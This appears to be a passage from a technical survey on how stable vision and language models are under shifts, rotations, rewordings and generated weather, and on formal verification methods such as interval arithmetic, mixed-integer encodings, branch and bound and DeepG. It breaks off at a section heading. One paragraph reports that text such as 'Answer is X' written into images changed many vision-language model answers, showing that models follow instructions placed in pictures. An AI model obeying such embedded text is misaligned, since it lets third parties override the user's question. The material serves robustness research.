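The nearest neighbour is much less stable than the label. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's neighbour 15.2 per cent of the time and its label 2.4 per cent of the time, so at least 12.8 per cent of the shifts changed the neighbour but not the label. This matters for programs that use DINOv2's internal numbers, for example to search a collection of pictures.

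A nearest-neighbour test examines only the network's final list of numbers. *SEIS* provides scores for every layer, and needs neither labels nor a description of the transformation. It works on a layer's feature maps for a batch of images and for their transformed copies. After discarding minor variation, a standard method called canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted combination of positions in the original maps that varies closely with a weighted combination of positions in the transformed maps. It finds several such pairs. If ρᵢ is the correlation for pair *i*, and *wᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the two sets of weights, the scores are

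equivariance = average of ρᵢ

invariance = average of ρᵢ · |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score is high if a linear formula could still recover the spatial information. A high invariance score also requires that information to stay in the same positions, so that the two sets of weights point in the same direction.

The researchers checked the invariance and equivariance scores on feature maps of handwritten digits. When they left the maps unchanged, both scores were close to 1. When they shifted, scaled or rotated the maps, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 but the invariance score fell sharply. Random maps scored near zero on both.

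They then applied small rotations, shifts and changes of scale to the input of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34, so even the deepest layer was far from invariant. Engineers can use these scores to help find the layer where a network loses information about position, but can't convert them into the share of labels that change.

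### Snow and other gradual changes

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to produce changes such as snow, which no simple formula can add to a clear photograph. For each class of object and each kind of change, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator towards that change. Multiplying the weights for snow by a number *s* sets the amount of snow. They switched the weights off during the early steps of generation, when the generator sets the picture's layout, so the object roughly keeps its shape as the snow gets heavier.

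The benchmark has 14 changes in weather and artistic style, each at five levels. For each image, the failure point is the smallest *s* at which the classifier gets the label wrong. The researchers don't need to label the images by hand to find this point, because they chose which object to generate in each one.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking depended on both the kind of change and its severity. One classifier may do better than another in light snow but worse in heavy snow. Engineers choosing between them therefore need to know how much snow the operational design domain includes, and can't rely on a single snow test. The failure point is only the first severity level at which a classifier fails. The classifier may recover at the next level, so success in heavy snow doesn't guarantee success in light snow.

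Generated pictures introduce errors of their own. In heavy snow the object may disappear, which makes the original label wrong. In a sample that people had checked, an automatic filter removed 88 per cent of such pictures, but also 12 per cent of the good ones. Some of the failures in heavy snow may therefore come from the generator. ResNet-50 labelled only 74 per cent of a set of generated pictures correctly without any added weather, so the fall in accuracy when weather is added is more informative than the accuracy itself.

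### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, such as a question about the picture, and produces an answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each picture. They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, added or cropped a border, shrank it to 90 per cent of its size, rotated it by 30 degrees either way or wrote short text across it. They also had a language model reword each question in ten ways.

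The table gives results on NaturalBench, a set of questions that are easy for people but hard for these models. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions about only the first 560 pictures. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Pictures with a change under some shift | Pictures with a change under some rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
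| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 27% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 15% |

In one example, the question is whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer from "yes" to "no". Its probability for "yes" changed by a large amount, so the model wasn't simply undecided. In these shifts, pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the results don't show how the models respond when a camera moves. Some of the changes under rotation may be correct, as when the question is whether a squirrel is climbing up. But rotation also changed many answers to questions that don't depend on direction.

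Rewording had a similar effect. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the same answer to every version of the question for 67 per cent of the samples. For 55 per cent, neither rewording nor any of the changes to the picture altered the answer. The model was right on 89 per cent of these stable samples, compared with 79 per cent of all samples. Stable answers were therefore more likely to be correct, but about one in nine was still wrong.

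Rosenfeld and colleagues used this link to train a simple classifier to predict whether a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, would answer a question correctly, based only on how stable smaller open models were on the same question. The classifier identified 40 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, and 92 per cent of the answers it picked were correct. Using Gemini's own confidence instead identified only 21 per cent of the correct answers at the same precision.

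Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested newer open models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-OneVision families with similar changes. They used multiple-choice questions and took the option with the highest probability as the answer, which avoids the randomness of generated text. For Qwen3-VL 2B, 6.2 per cent of wrap-around shifts changed the answer, and for 16.8 per cent of pictures at least one shift did. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had almost the same rates, although the questions were different.

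Accuracy can hide this instability. In one set of 27,944 pictures, shifting the image made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. Accuracy therefore fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, even though at least 4.7 per cent of the answers changed.

Writing text such as "Answer is X" across the picture changed 19.2 per cent of the answers. Random letters changed 6.4 per cent and an empty box 4.3 per cent, so most of the effect came from the model reading the text and following it. The test therefore measures whether the model follows instructions placed in a picture, rather than whether it is invariant to harmless changes.

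The distinction affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger models are no more stable. In Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 47 per cent in the 4B model to 53 per cent in the 12B, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47 to 67 per cent. That share includes pictures with instructions written on them. Larger models may be better at reading such instructions, which would make them look less stable without making them more sensitive to shifts.

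Wani and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal numbers moved, relative to the typical distance between two unrelated pictures. In Qwen3-VL 2B, a shift moved the numbers by 4 per cent of that distance on average, a rotation by 9 per cent and a written instruction by 78 per cent. The model still kept its answer for about four in five of the pictures with instructions, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the processing behind it was unchanged.

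The 78 per cent figure partly reflects differences in the text the model generated. Measuring just before the model began to answer avoids this. At that point, the cosine similarity between the numbers for the original and altered pictures (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.99 for shifts and 0.87 for written instructions. Both figures are averages over all the altered pictures, including those that changed the model's answer.

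Pixel noise found by deliberate search did far more damage than these changes. Wani and colleagues searched for such noise of at most 8/255 per value (about 3 per cent of the brightness range) and succeeded in more than 79 per cent of cases.

### A test on brain scans

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.4. The researchers gave the models MRI scans of 90 patients and asked which of two kinds of brain tumour each patient had, allowing "unsure" as an answer. They reversed the order of the slices, the pictures that make up a scan, swapped the order in which the question named the two tumours, or reworded the question.

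They also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. This tests sensitivity, because the model should now answer "unsure". A specialist who examined 30 of these reduced scans answered "unsure" every time. The table gives the results for scans taken with a contrast agent.

| Model | Changed when slices reversed | Changed when tumour names swapped | Changed when question reworded | Still gave a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
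|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7.8% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.9% | 59.1% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

MedGemma, the only one of the four models with special medical training, was the least stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks fairly reliable when judged only on rewording, but it gave a diagnosis for more than half of the scans that were missing the evidence.

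On another type of scan, where all four models were less accurate, reversing the order of the slices changed 14.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers and 48.9 per cent of MedGemma's. It also led GPT-5.4 to place the tumour on the opposite side of the brain in up to 20.5 per cent of cases, although none of the slices had been mirrored.

These percentages are imprecise because there were only 90 patients. GPT-5.4's 5.6 per cent is five patients, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 12 per cent.

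### Separating the transformation from chance

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability *p* to the original question and *q* to a reworded one. The probability that two runs on the original disagree is 2p(1 − p). The probability that a run on the original disagrees with a run on the reworded question is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the rewording has no effect, but both probabilities are 18 per cent. A tester who ran both versions of many such questions once each would therefore see about 18 per cent of the answers change.

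To find the effect of the rewording, the tester has to run both versions several times. Subtracting the average disagreement between repeats of the same question from the disagreement between the two questions gives

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, the two questions get different answers 34 per cent of the time. Chance accounts for 30 percentage points of this, and the other 4 come from the difference of 0.2 between the probabilities.

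Random variation in a model's outputs can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 10 to 34 per cent of the variation in outputs.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable word each time, which removes most of the randomness. Some remains because how the computer rounds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. This may affect the GPT-4o figures above. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off, but GPT-4o's answers still changed 8 per cent of the time whether the pictures were shifted, rotated, given a border or shrunk. These rates may be so similar partly because some answers would have changed even if the pictures had not. Running the model repeatedly on the unaltered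 pictures would show how often this happens.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a way to study the two causes separately in models that operate a computer. One set of tests removes as much randomness as possible by using a temperature of zero, software whose results don't depend on other requests, and a fixed plan for the task. Another set makes harmless changes to what appears on the screen.

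Marking can also make an answer appear to change when only its format has, for example if a program accepts "B" but not "(B)". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much of language models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from evaluation methods rather than from the models. It measures sensitivity by the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings. Like any comparison of accuracies, this misses changes when as many answers become correct as become incorrect.

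### Language agents

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 19 problems in mathematics, science and economics. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser, but despite the title, these models used no tools and only wrote out a solution. The researchers paraphrased each problem, reordered its facts, made it longer or shorter, or presented it as an exam question or a business case. They scored how closely the text of each solution resembled a reference solution, and called a result stable if rewording the problem changed the score by less than 0.05.

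| Family | Smaller model | Stable results | Larger model | Stable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30B | 79.6% | 235B | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 70B | 50.7% | 405B | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 27.0% | 120B | 64.5% |

For a seventh model, DeepSeek-R1, 67.1 per cent of results were stable. By this measure, the larger model was less stable than the smaller one in the Qwen3 family but clearly more stable in the other two families. De Zarzà and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family.

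The percentages are also hard to interpret as measurements of invariance. Each model solved each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the differences are due to chance. The figures match 152 cases per model, or eight versions of each problem. One version is an exact copy, included to measure chance variation. Another adds a misleading comparison, which lowered every model's score but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning. Solutions with similar text can also give different answers, such as "12 metres" and "21 metres".

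In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) used a better criterion for agents, which is the state of the system after the agent finishes. Two wordings of a request to book a flight should lead to the same booking, even if the agent takes different steps or describes the result differently. Gupta tested agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks involving calendars, travel, customer support and online shopping.

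The Gemini agents succeeded in 96.9 per cent of runs with the original wording and 88.1 per cent with more heavily altered wording. For GPT-4o, success fell from 95.0 to 88.8 per cent. Besides paraphrases, the altered requests contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, which probably made them harder to follow. Rewording alone may therefore have had a smaller effect.

For Gemini, the percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs each, half of which included simulated faults such as timeouts. The agents attempted each version of a task only twice under the same conditions, and they didn't always get the same result. On travel tasks without faults, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs but succeeded both times in only 75 per cent of cases.

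Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. To separate chance from the effect of wording, the researchers ran each task five times as written and then in five paraphrased versions. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of the identical runs, its consistency on that task is

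(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was modest for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero where possible.

For paraphrases, they divided the success rate on the reworded tasks by the success rate on the original ones. Sensitivity to wording varied considerably between models, and the newest models were modestly better. Most models performed well despite changes to data formats and tool names, and even with simulated faults. But the ratio may understate the effect of rewording, because it stays at 1 if a paraphrase makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed.

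*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) measured how much more recent models' scores vary between repeated attempts at the same programming task, without any rewording. Within a task, the standard deviation of the score was 7.3 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and in at least one run on 36. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all five runs on 9 tasks and in at least one run on 47.

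These results indicate how carefully someone would have to test the models' response to rewording, though they don't measure that response. If the runs are independent, the difference between two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on the same task has a standard deviation of about 24 points. Comparing one run on the original task with one run on a paraphrase would therefore show almost nothing about the paraphrase's effect on that task.

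## Proving tolerance to bounded perturbations

Testing can find noise that changes a network's label, but finding none doesn't mean that none exists. A proof can rule out such noise within a given bound because it works with ranges of values instead of individual pictures, so it covers every noisy version at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

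h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network labels the input "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, so the score is 2 and the label is A.

Suppose each input can change by up to ε. The simplest way to prove something about the label is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Here h₁ is at least 3 − 2ε and h₂ is at most 1 + 2ε, so

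score ≥ (3 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 2 − 4ε

This is positive if ε is below 0.5, which proves that the label stays the same under all changes smaller than 0.5 per input.

The exact limit on ε is 1. For any ε below 1, x₁ + x₂ stays positive. If x₁ − x₂ is also positive, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂. Both scores are positive because x₂ starts at 1 and falls by less than 1. Lowering x₂ by exactly 1 makes the score zero and the label B.

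Interval arithmetic proves only half of the true tolerance because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though they depend on the same inputs. The smallest h₁ requires a low x₁ and the largest h₂ requires a high x₁, so the two can't occur together.

### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval arithmetic is an incomplete method, which means it can end without an answer. For ε = 0.9, it shows only that the score is at least −1.6, which neither proves that the label is stable nor produces an input with the wrong label. The network does in fact tolerate changes of 0.9. "Not certified" therefore means only that nobody has found a proof.

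Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample. Checking both cases separately, as above, is complete for this network. But each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with 100 of them can have up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Complete methods are designed to rule out most cases without examining each one, but they still often run out of time, and then they too give no answer.

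### The maximum perturbation bound

Cheng and colleagues used a complete method to measure the resilience of a whole classifier rather than its tolerance at one input. They measured the size of a perturbation by the sum norm. Write *a* for an input, ε for a perturbation with parts ε₁ to ε_d, and p_j for the softmax probability of class *j*. The maximum perturbation bound for class *m*, written Φ_m, is the largest number for which the following holds:

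if p_m(a) ≥ α · p_j(a) for every other class j, and |ε₁| + … + |ε_d| < Φ_m,

then at most k − 1 other classes have p_j(a + ε) ≥ p_m(a + ε)

The number α sets how clearly class *m* must win before the perturbation, and *k* sets how many other classes must score at least as high as *m* afterwards for the result to count as a failure. The bound for the whole network is the smallest Φ_m across all classes.

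With *k* = 1, the bound guarantees that the label stays the same. Cheng and colleagues used *k* = 2 in their experiments, so their measured bounds guarantee only that the original class stays among the top two.

Without α, inputs on a decision boundary would reduce the bound for *k* = 1 to zero, for the same reason that a useful classifier can't be resilient at every input. The two-input network shows how α prevents this. Give class B a constant score of 0. Class A is then at least α times as probable as B when its score is at least ln α, the natural logarithm of α. The score changes by at most 2 per unit of total input change, and it does change that fast where x₁ is large. So with *k* = 1,

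Φ_A = (ln α) / 2

This is 0 for α = 1, about 0.05 for α = 1.1 and about 0.35 for α = 2.

Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 keeps only inputs whose winning class has a probability above 0.95. This is true with two classes, but with ten, each of the other nine could have 1/25 of the winning class's probability, which would leave the winning class with only 0.74.

### Encoding the network as an optimisation problem

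To compute Φ_m, Cheng and colleagues turned the network into a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. ReLU isn't linear, so they described each unit with an extra variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. If *z* is the number that enters the unit and *h* is the number that leaves it, the conditions are

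h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

z ≤ bM and z ≥ −(1 − b)M

h ≤ z + (1 − b)M and h ≤ bM

Here *M* is an upper bound on the absolute value of *z*. If *b* is 1, the conditions require *z* to be at least zero and *h* to equal *z*. If *b* is 0, they require *z* to be at most zero and *h* to be zero. This is called a big-M encoding.

The full problem contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. Write s_j for the score of class *j* before softmax. The software then has to

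minimise |ε₁| + … + |ε_d|

subject to s_m(a) ≥ ln α + s_j(a) for every other class j,

and s_j(a + ε) ≥ s_m(a + ε) for at least k other classes

It searches over all inputs and all perturbations together for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, and the size of that perturbation is Φ_m. Using ln α removes the softmax function, which has no linear form. Two further tricks make the rest linear:

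- A new variable eᵢ replaces each |εᵢ|, with the conditions eᵢ ≥ εᵢ and eᵢ ≥ −εᵢ. Minimising the sum pushes eᵢ down to |εᵢ|.
- Each rival class gets a variable c_j that must be 0 or 1. The c_j must add up to at least *k*, and a big-M condition makes class *j* catch up with *m* whenever c_j is 1.

For networks that use the arctangent function instead of ReLU, Cheng and colleagues approximated arctangent with an error below 0.0038. The resulting bound can be lower than the true bound but never higher, so it is still a safe guarantee.

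The choice of *M* greatly affects speed, because the software begins by letting *b* take fractional values. If *z* is 1, *h* should also be 1, but with a fractional *b* the conditions allow *h* to be as large as (*z* + *M*)/2. This limit is 1.9 if *M* is 2.8, but about 5,000 if *M* is 10,000, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues therefore used interval arithmetic to find a small *M* for each unit. If a unit's range doesn't include zero, the unit is always on or always off and needs no *b*. They tightened the ranges by solving small optimisation problems that covered a few layers at a time. They had the software settle units in early layers first, because these influence all later ones. They also gave it a starting solution, the smallest damaging perturbation for one input. These measures made the search about 100 times faster than a plain encoding, and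 running it on many processors made it faster still.

### What the 2017 experiments could prove

One test network controlled an agent in a simple game, using 27 readings of the distance to apples, poison and walls. It had only 15 hidden neurons, and the software found each of these bounds in less than half a second:

| α | Maximum perturbation bound for one action |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.154 |
| 1.2 | 0.301 |
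| 1.5 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 | 1.273 |

The bound rises because a higher α excludes more low-confidence inputs, not because the network gets better. Two networks can therefore be compared only at the same α.

The largest networks with a computed bound had 70 hidden neurons and made driving decisions in a highway simulator. One calculation took 37 minutes with 360-fold parallel processing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes needed a high α to finish, which in one case was 78.

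For handwritten digits, they checked only whether a perturbation below a given size could cause a failure, one image at a time, on networks with 100 or 200 hidden neurons. Of 20 such checks, 8 hit the one-hour time limit when *M* was 10,000 everywhere, and 2 still did with the improved encoding. The improvements slowed some easy checks, one of them from half a second to more than five minutes.

Cheng and colleagues add that perturbation bounds don't generally cover changes such as scaling or rotation.

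### Branch and bound with linear limits

Today's best tools are also complete for many networks, but they use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic and split the problem into cases only where necessary. The two-input network shows how this works at ε = 0.9, where interval arithmetic failed.

The first unit is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. For the second, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.8 and 2.8, so it may be on or off. A straight line drawn between the ends of the ReLU graph over this range never falls below the graph, which gives

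h₂ ≤ 0.778 (x₁ − x₂ + 0.8)

score ≥ 0.222x₁ + 1.778x₂ − 0.622

This is called a linear relaxation. It keeps track of how both units depend on the same inputs. The limit is lowest at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is −0.2. That is much closer to a proof than −1.6, but not yet enough. (The same calculation does succeed for every ε below 0.83.)

Next, we split the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ − x₂ is below zero, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the network tolerates changes of up to 0.9.

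This method is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the tool calculates limits for each case, drops the cases it can prove and splits the others again. It may split a case by whether a unit is on or off, as here, or by dividing the range of an input. It can also search for a counterexample, which settles the question immediately if found. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this approach and run it on graphics processors.

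### Results of the verification competitions

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, so a "solved" problem may be one where the network lacks the property. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

In 2025, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the competition, or 95 per cent. (Its α is unrelated to the one above.) It won again in July 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main part had grown from 16 sets of problems to 24 and added several difficult ones, so the slightly lower share isn't a sign of decline.

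The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 sets. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
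| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all the problems. Without them, the share of problems the winner solved falls from 94 to 91 per cent. On the traffic signs, the winner solved 80 per cent of the problems, all by finding counterexamples rather than proving properties.

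The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The ImageNet network is by far the largest, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The results for the small photographs understate how often a proof would succeed on ordinary test images, because the team that proposed the problems had removed images for which a simpler method could find a proof.

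SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear limits but never splits a problem into cases, so its results show how much the splitting adds. In 2026 it solved 1,551 problems, less than half as many as the winner. It proved 120 properties on a set of malware classifiers, where the winner proved 121, but it proved none for the small photographs.

Nearly every image problem concerns a single photograph. Proofs about every possible input are feasible when a network has few input variables. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether small control networks, with two to six input variables, meet a safety condition throughout their operating range. The winner solved all 12, proving the condition for 6 networks and finding counterexamples for the other 6.

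### Unfinished proofs and wrong ones

Engineers can make proofs easier through certified training, which uses limits from methods such as interval arithmetic as part of the training objective. Before the 2026 competition, one of its organisers trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

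| Images and tolerance per value | Network | Correct without noise | Certified correct | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

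CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. We can't tell from the first two rows which network tolerates the noise on more images, although the standard network looks more resilient, because each timeout could be either a success or a failure. The wide network's true share lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent, and the standard network's between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. Networks trained for the larger tolerance, 8/255, label far fewer ordinary photographs correctly than those trained for 2/255.

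A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems on small photographs. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of one in a million in checking other tools' counterexamples, they counted 19 of those proofs as wrong. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another 50 problems had deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but two other tools reported proofs of 12 and 18 of the false properties, as Kaulen and colleagues show.

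Rounding makes some of these disputes hard to settle, because the same counterexample can change the label on one computer and not on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples. They accepted counterexamples that missed by at most 0.0001 in the output, but didn't use these near misses to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. In the longer term, they want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

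Such checks may become more important as AI writes more of the tools. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The time these proofs take limits how engineers can use them. The competition allowed 100 seconds per problem for the small photographs, about 3,000 times the interval between frames from a camera recording 30 frames per second. Engineers can therefore certify a set of test photographs in advance, but they can't count on a proof for each new frame while the car is moving.

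## Proving invariance to rotation, scaling and camera movement

A noise ball that contains every rotated version of a picture is too large for a verifier, the software that analyses the network, to prove anything useful. To prove that rotating the picture doesn't change a network's output, engineers need a much smaller set that still contains every rotated version and that the verifier can handle. They can find one because all the pixels depend on a single angle.

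### The curve each pixel follows

Software rotates a picture by working backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it finds the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the four nearest ones and gives more weight to the closer ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. The new pixel's value is

value(θ) = I(i cos θ + j sin θ, j cos θ − i sin θ)

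Here θ is the angle, *i* and *j* give the pixel's position relative to the centre, and *I* stands for the blending.

As θ changes, the matching point moves along an arc. For a pixel 14 places from the centre, a 30° rotation gives an arc about 7 pixels long. The point can pass from the background into a pen stroke and out again, so the pixel brightens and then darkens. The curve of the pixel's brightness against θ can also have a kink wherever the point moves from one group of four pixels to the next.

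The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value over the whole range of angles. This ignores that all the pixels share the same angle, so the enclosure includes pictures in which one pixel has its value for 5° and its neighbour has its value for 25°. Interval arithmetic failed on the two-input network in the previous section for the same reason.

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared interval arithmetic with their own method, DeepG. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, they certified 7.1 per cent of the images with interval arithmetic and 87.8 per cent with DeepG. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 0 and 77 per cent. These percentages exclude images that the network mislabelled before any change.

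### DeepG's three steps

DeepG encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines, one below it and one above. It finds the lower line as follows, and the upper one in the same way:

1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG rotates the picture by several angles within the range. It then finds the line that is closest to the sampled values on average without rising above any of them.
2. **Bound the slope.** Between the samples, the curve may still dip below the line. DeepG calculates a limit *L* on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. If the gap is *r* in the middle of an interval of width *w*, it can't be smaller than *r* − *Lw*/2 anywhere in that interval. DeepG keeps dividing the least certain intervals until it knows the worst dip to within a chosen tolerance.
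3. **Shift the line.** DeepG lowers the line by the worst dip plus the tolerance. The line is now sound, which means that it stays below the curve at every angle in the range and not only at the samples.

Balunovic and colleagues work through an example with one pixel of a digit, for rotation angles θ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best linear lower bound for these samples is 1.07 − 0.90θ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. This line isn't a lower bound at every angle, because at angle 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel value exceeds 1. A search estimated that the pixel's value falls at most 0.08 below the line, with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowered the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90θ.

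A single lower limit for the whole range could be no higher than 0.44, because the pixel gets that dark at an angle of 0.7. The sloping line gives a limit of 0.88 at an angle of 0.1, where the true value is 0.98. The verifier also receives the same θ for every pixel, so it can account for how the pixels change together.

The training method strongly affects how often such proofs succeed. Balunovic and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in several ways and tested it on shifts of up to two pixels. They also tried 100 random shifts of each image, looking for one that changed the label.

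| Training | Accuracy | Random shifts found a failure | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| With shifted examples | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| With damaging noise | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| With both | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

When the network was trained with shifted examples alone, about half of the images had neither a known failure nor a proof. Adding noise to the training settled many of these cases. The enclosure contains extra pictures that resemble noisy versions of the shifted ones, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify, even when nobody expects noise in use.

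DeepG also certified 91.1 per cent of the images for a larger network, with 312,000 neurons, but only for rotations of up to 2° in either direction. The verifier took nearly nine minutes per image on average.

### More lines per pixel

A single straight line fits a sharply bent curve badly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two lines below the curve and two above it. At each angle, the higher of the two lower lines is the lower limit. This works best for curves with one sharp bend. When a curve has many bends, the two lines on each side are nearly parallel and help little more than one would.

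On one small convolutional network, the second line raised the share of digits certified for rotations of up to 10° from 20 to 48 per cent, in tests on 50 images with a limit of 30 minutes each. The gain was smaller on a problem from the DeepG paper, in which digits were rotated by up to 30°. DeepG had certified 87.8 per cent of the correctly labelled images. Batten and colleagues certified 90.8 per cent with one line and 92.9 per cent with two, so more of the improvement came from their verifier than from the second line. Their verifier is complete and scales poorly to large networks.

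### What Super-DeepG changes

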